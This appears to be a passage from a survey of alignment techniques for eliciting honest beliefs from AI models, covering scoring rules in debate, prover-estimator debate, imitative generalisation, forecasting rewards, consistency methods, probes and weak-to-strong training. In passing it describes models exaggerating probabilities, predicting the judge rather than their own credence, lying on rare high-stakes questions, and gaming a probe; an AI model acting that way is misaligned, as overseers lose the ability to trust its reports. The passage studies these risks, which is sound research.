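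### Scoring a stated probability

A model that can't give an argument for a belief can still report how probable it considers the belief. Training it to report this honestly is hard, and the obvious reward in a debate trains it to exaggerate instead. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim with a 98% chance of being true, where one debater gives a probability of 98% and the other gives 99.99%. If the win goes to the debater who gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the second debater wins 98% of the time.

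Their solution is to train debaters on a proper scoring rule instead of on wins. Under such a rule, debaters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. One example is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that a debater gave to the true outcome. A perfect forecast scores 0 and every other forecast scores less. The honest debater can expect

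0.98 × ln 0.98 + 0.02 × ln 0.02 = −0.098,

and the other debater can expect

0.98 × ln 0.9999 + 0.02 × ln 0.0001 = −0.184.

The exaggeration helps a little in the 98 cases out of 100 where the claim is true, but does much more harm in the other two.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) points out that proper scoring rules all make the same report optimal but can give a model different signals when it learns from a limited number of examples. The table compares the logarithmic score with the Brier score, for which lower is better.

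| Stated probability | Contests won | Expected logarithmic score | Same, with a 1% floor | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2% | −0.098 | −0.098 | 0.0392 |
| 99.99% | 98% | −0.184 | −0.092 | 0.0400 |

Under the Brier score, the exaggeration raises an already small error by only about 2%, a difference that noisy results could easily hide from a model. The logarithmic score penalizes it far more, but a debater who gave the true outcome a probability of zero would score minus infinity. Programmers therefore often treat every probability below some floor as equal to the floor. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents on questions with known outcomes, notes that the score is then no longer exactly proper. With a floor as high as 1%, the exaggerating debater again gets the better score.

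With a scoring rule, trainers can evaluate a model's stated probability without requiring reasons. The retinal network could state a probability of 0.97 that an eye belongs to a male patient, and trainers could score it against the patient's record. But someone must still determine the outcome used for scoring, and the rule gives the model an incentive to predict only that outcome honestly. The model in the earlier example gives answer A a credence of 0.7, but the judge will choose A 45% of the time. If the judge's choice counts as the outcome, a report of 0.7 has an expected logarithmic score of −0.82 and a report of 0.45 has one of −0.69, so the model scores best by predicting the judge's choice instead of reporting its own credence in A.

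If a model's only reward is its score on a random sample of questions that trainers later settle, honest reports have the highest expected reward even when the sample is one question in a thousand, as long as the model cannot tell which questions will be sampled. This leaves trainers better off than in the earlier two-answer calculation, where correctness had to make up more than a fifth of the reward. The model learns more slowly from a smaller sample. Adding a reward for persuading the judge would bring back the conflict between reporting honestly and being persuasive.

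### Doubting an argument without finding its flaw

Nobody can settle every claim in a long argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which one model, the prover, makes an argument and another, the estimator, assigns probabilities to its claims without having to offer a counterargument. The protocol is meant for obfuscated arguments, where a debater may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the flaw.

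1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator states the probability that the right answer is yes. The more probable the estimator makes the prover's answer, the larger the small reward that the prover can expect at this point.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks its claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator states how likely the subclaims are to be true, including how they depend on each other.
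4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each subclaim as true or false, and a fixed rule determines whether the main claim would then hold. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction that the prover predicted, the prover gains. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2 with that subclaim in place of the main claim. In the last round, the human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

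The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and the stakes rise each round. The estimator can therefore lose in two ways, by giving inconsistent probabilities or by disagreeing with the judge at the end.

Suppose a prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims that must all be true. Exactly one is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator can say just that: one of the ten is false, and each is equally likely to be the one. Each subclaim then has a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, and

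0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Here the estimator can stop the prover from gaining an advantage by honestly saying that it doesn't know, whereas in ordinary debate it would have had to find the false subclaim.

The theorem needs a measure of how fragile an argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Let d be the number of times the debate moves down to a subclaim. The theorem then has two parts.

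- **Completeness.** If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable, an honest prover can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness.** For every prover there is an estimator, with a limited amount of extra computing power, that keeps the prover's average reward to at most s/ρ^(d+1) plus a small margin. Here s is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly.

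A prover that often lies therefore earns less than an honest one. If the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then adapts to it, the prover's best strategy is to answer nearly every question correctly.

The guaranteed reward shrinks as ρ grows. In one example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten steps that must all be right has a ρ of 10. With d = 3, the guaranteed reward is 1/256 for the drug and 1/10,000 for the ten steps, so the second would give a much weaker training signal. Each claim must also have few subclaims, because the formula for the amount of computing the estimator needs contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten.

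Without stability, the protocol still protects the judge from false answers, but it may also reject true ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish true but fragile arguments from false ones. The current version of the paper revises the definition of stability to correct an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

It is unclear how often stable arguments exist. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary written before the paper was corrected, that enough independent pieces of evidence would guarantee one, but the corrected paper does not include that result. In a comment on the summary, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think the protocol solved the original examples of obfuscated arguments. For Barnes, the difficulty had always been accepting honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, since a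 judge can easily be safe by rejecting both. Barnes added that people in the earlier physics debates might have done better with several independent lines of evidence, but that models may also know things for which they have no argument that people could understand.

That last group includes the retinal network. As an estimator, it could doubt the claim "female" without giving a reason. As a prover, it would have to break the claim "male" into subclaims. If it could only repeat that the eye is male, a judge who cannot tell would have to rule on that claim in the last round, and the estimator would do best to predict the judge's guess. The protocol therefore lets a model's unexplained doubts count without giving its unexplained beliefs any more credit than before.

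Training experiments have not yet shown whether the theory works in practice. Guan and Hou trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long stories, and neither the prover nor the estimator learned reliably. The smallest model's estimator was right about 60% of the time throughout, and its prover barely changed. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator kept answering close to 50% even though it could read the story. Guan and Hou see a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn through training, but they don't regard their results as a refutation. The debates were also shallow and did not test obfuscated arguments. Models that can't break a claim into relevant parts don't meet the theorem's conditions, so the results are better evidence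 about the models than about the protocol.

### Instructions that let people make the judgement

Imitative generalisation puts a model's knowledge into instructions that help people answer the questions themselves. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes explains the idea with photographs of dogs. The labellers know what dogs look like but cannot name the breeds. They have one set of photographs with correct labels, in which every husky happens to be on snow, and a second set without labels, in which some huskies are on grass.

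An ordinary classifier might learn that white pixels in the bottom half of a picture mean "husky", and fail on grass. Imitative generalisation instead searches for a text z, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf". The best text is the one with the highest value of

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z).

The first term measures how plausible people find the instructions before seeing any data. The second measures how strongly a person following the instructions would expect the correct label yᵢ for each photograph xᵢ, added up over all the labelled photographs. Asking people about every possible set of instructions would take too long, so models learn to imitate their answers to both questions.

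People then use the winning text to label a sample of the second set, and a final model learns to imitate those labels on the rest. People use their own sense of what a breed is to make the risky generalization from snow to grass, so the final model only has to label photographs of the same kind as those it trained on.

In this example the snow rule and the fluffy-dog rule fit the labelled photographs equally well, so the choice between them depends on which is more plausible. But if the snow rule fits even slightly better, enough photographs can outweigh its lower plausibility. Suppose people find the fluffy-dog rule 10,000 times as plausible, a lead of 9.2 on the logarithmic scale. The snow rule is easy to apply, so a person using it gives the correct label a probability of 99%, compared with 95% for someone working from a verbal description of a dog. Each photograph then reduces the fluffy-dog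 rule's lead by 0.041, and the snow rule overtakes it after about 220 photographs.

This makes Barnes's main doubt about the method more serious, which is that a breed may be much harder to explain in words than to teach by example. People who look for describable features may do worse than people who just recognise the dog. A complete account of what a vision model knows would be extremely long, and it is even less clear how to write instructions about the way proteins fold. If the real knowledge is hard to describe, the search may settle on a shortcut that is easy to describe, and the method would then also penalise knowledge that is hard to put into words.

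The retinal studies offer a rough test. Ophthalmologists improved after training in the features that Delavari and colleagues had put into words, but they still performed far below the strongest network. The researchers had found those features by hand, with a weak network, so a proper search might do better.

Diagrams could convey more than text. Barnes also suggests giving people the neural network itself, with notes on what its parts detect. A note might say that one neuron responds to dogs' ears, and people could then use the network's output without having to describe an ear. They would have to judge whether the notes were true, because a snow detector labeled "husky detector" could fit the training photographs as well as a real husky detector would. If a supposed husky detector responded only to snow, not to ears or tails, people could reject the note as implausible.

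Christiano later took a similar view in the comments on *Learning the prior*. To match an ordinary network, the instructions might have to look a lot like that network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers it learns in training. People would then need to understand the network well enough to reason with it, which is close to the problem they started with.

### Waiting for the outcome

Other training signals do not require anyone to put knowledge into words. The most direct is the outcome of the event being predicted. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, to forecast real events using only information from before each event, then rewarded it with a proper scoring rule once the outcome was known. Its Brier score improved by 27% and its calibration error fell by half. It also outperformed a version about seven times its size.

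The reward depended only on the outcome, so a forecaster was not penalized for relying on a pattern it could not describe. If the judge also needs an explanation, a translator could write one afterwards without changing the forecast.

Outcomes arrive late, and each one provides little information. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) explains that events with a well-calibrated forecast of 70% still fail to happen about 30% of the time, so judging whether a model is calibrated takes many forecasts. A model that is usually honest could lie about one important question without visibly damaging its record.

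Waiting also works only for questions that eventually get an answer. Nobody learns what would have happened under a plan they rejected, just as the pneumonia data could not show how patients with asthma would have fared at home. The answer to a question about harm several decades away would come too late to train the model people have to rely on now.

### Answers that fit together

A model's answers can be checked against each other much sooner. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) starts with a model's own labels for a set of questions. It splits them into groups, trains a copy of the model on all but one group, and has that copy relabel the remaining group. It also removes contradictions, such as answering yes to both "Is 17 × 6 equal to 102?" and "Is 17 × 6 equal to 112?" After many rounds, the labels are consistent and each is easy to predict from the others.

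Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, note that methods of this kind have matched training on correct labels. They explain this success by describing the methods as a search for the simplest set of answers that predict one another, starting from what a model learned in its original training. True answers tend to fit together because they describe the same world. In their theory, debate is an exact example of the same search, so its gains in accuracy may come partly from consistency rather than from the arguments themselves.

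But the answers most people would give, including their mistakes, may form a pattern as simple and consistent as the true answers do. If that pattern is more prominent in the model than the truth, a search for consistency could make the model's answers less accurate while making them look more orderly.

### Reading the belief directly

Probes, which need no statement from the model, have the same weakness when trainers have no correct answers to train them on. The clearest pattern in the activations may be something other than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) built datasets to test both probes and prompting methods for this weakness. Some datasets had a prominent feature unrelated to truth, some had far more answers of one kind than the other, and some contained questions that the model could not be expected to settle, including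 questions about values.

Every method in the study did worse with a prominent misleading feature present. Uneven datasets caused problems in some cases, and the methods were often overconfident about questions of value. Combining several predictors helped with some misleading features but did not solve the problem. Without correct answers to compare against, overseers might never notice such a failure.

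One alternative is to train a probe on easy questions with known answers and then use it on hard ones. The study's warning still applies, because the probe may learn something that goes with truth only on the easy questions. Even with correct answers to train on, Gekhman and colleagues' probe made a model only slightly more accurate when used to select among the model's answers. A probe may be more useful for choosing which answers to check more closely than as a reward, because a model could learn to score well on the probe without becoming more accurate.

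### Learning from a weaker teacher

In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from labels given by a weaker model or a person, without any arguments from either side. Researchers hope it will learn what the teacher was trying to do and not copy the teacher's mistakes. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) supports this hope in a mathematical model, where the weak teacher's labels draw out features that the strong model learned in its original training. Labels alone may therefore be enough to bring out knowledge that neither the teacher nor the student could explain.

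Training a student on a weaker teacher's labels works best when the teacher's mistakes have no pattern. If a teacher mislabels a random fifth of its examples, the correct answer is still the best prediction for each kind of question, and a capable student can become more accurate than the teacher. But a student can easily learn a consistent mistake, such as that of the judge used by Yue and Vance, which rejected nearly every correct answer about the capitals of former states. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, the student improves at first and then levels off at a point that depends on the teacher's bias. The paper also tested hundreds of checkpoints from different stages of language models' pre-training and found that the student began to surpass its teacher only after enough pre-training.

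Learning when to ignore the teacher may raise the limit on how well a student model can perform. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students in earlier work performed worse than models trained on correct answers. It trains a system to estimate which of the weak teacher's labels are right, and describes the result as nearly lossless. The lack of an argument for the labels is a smaller obstacle here than a teacher's bias across a whole class of questions, because a student that matches the teacher on all of them will appear to have learned the task perfectly.
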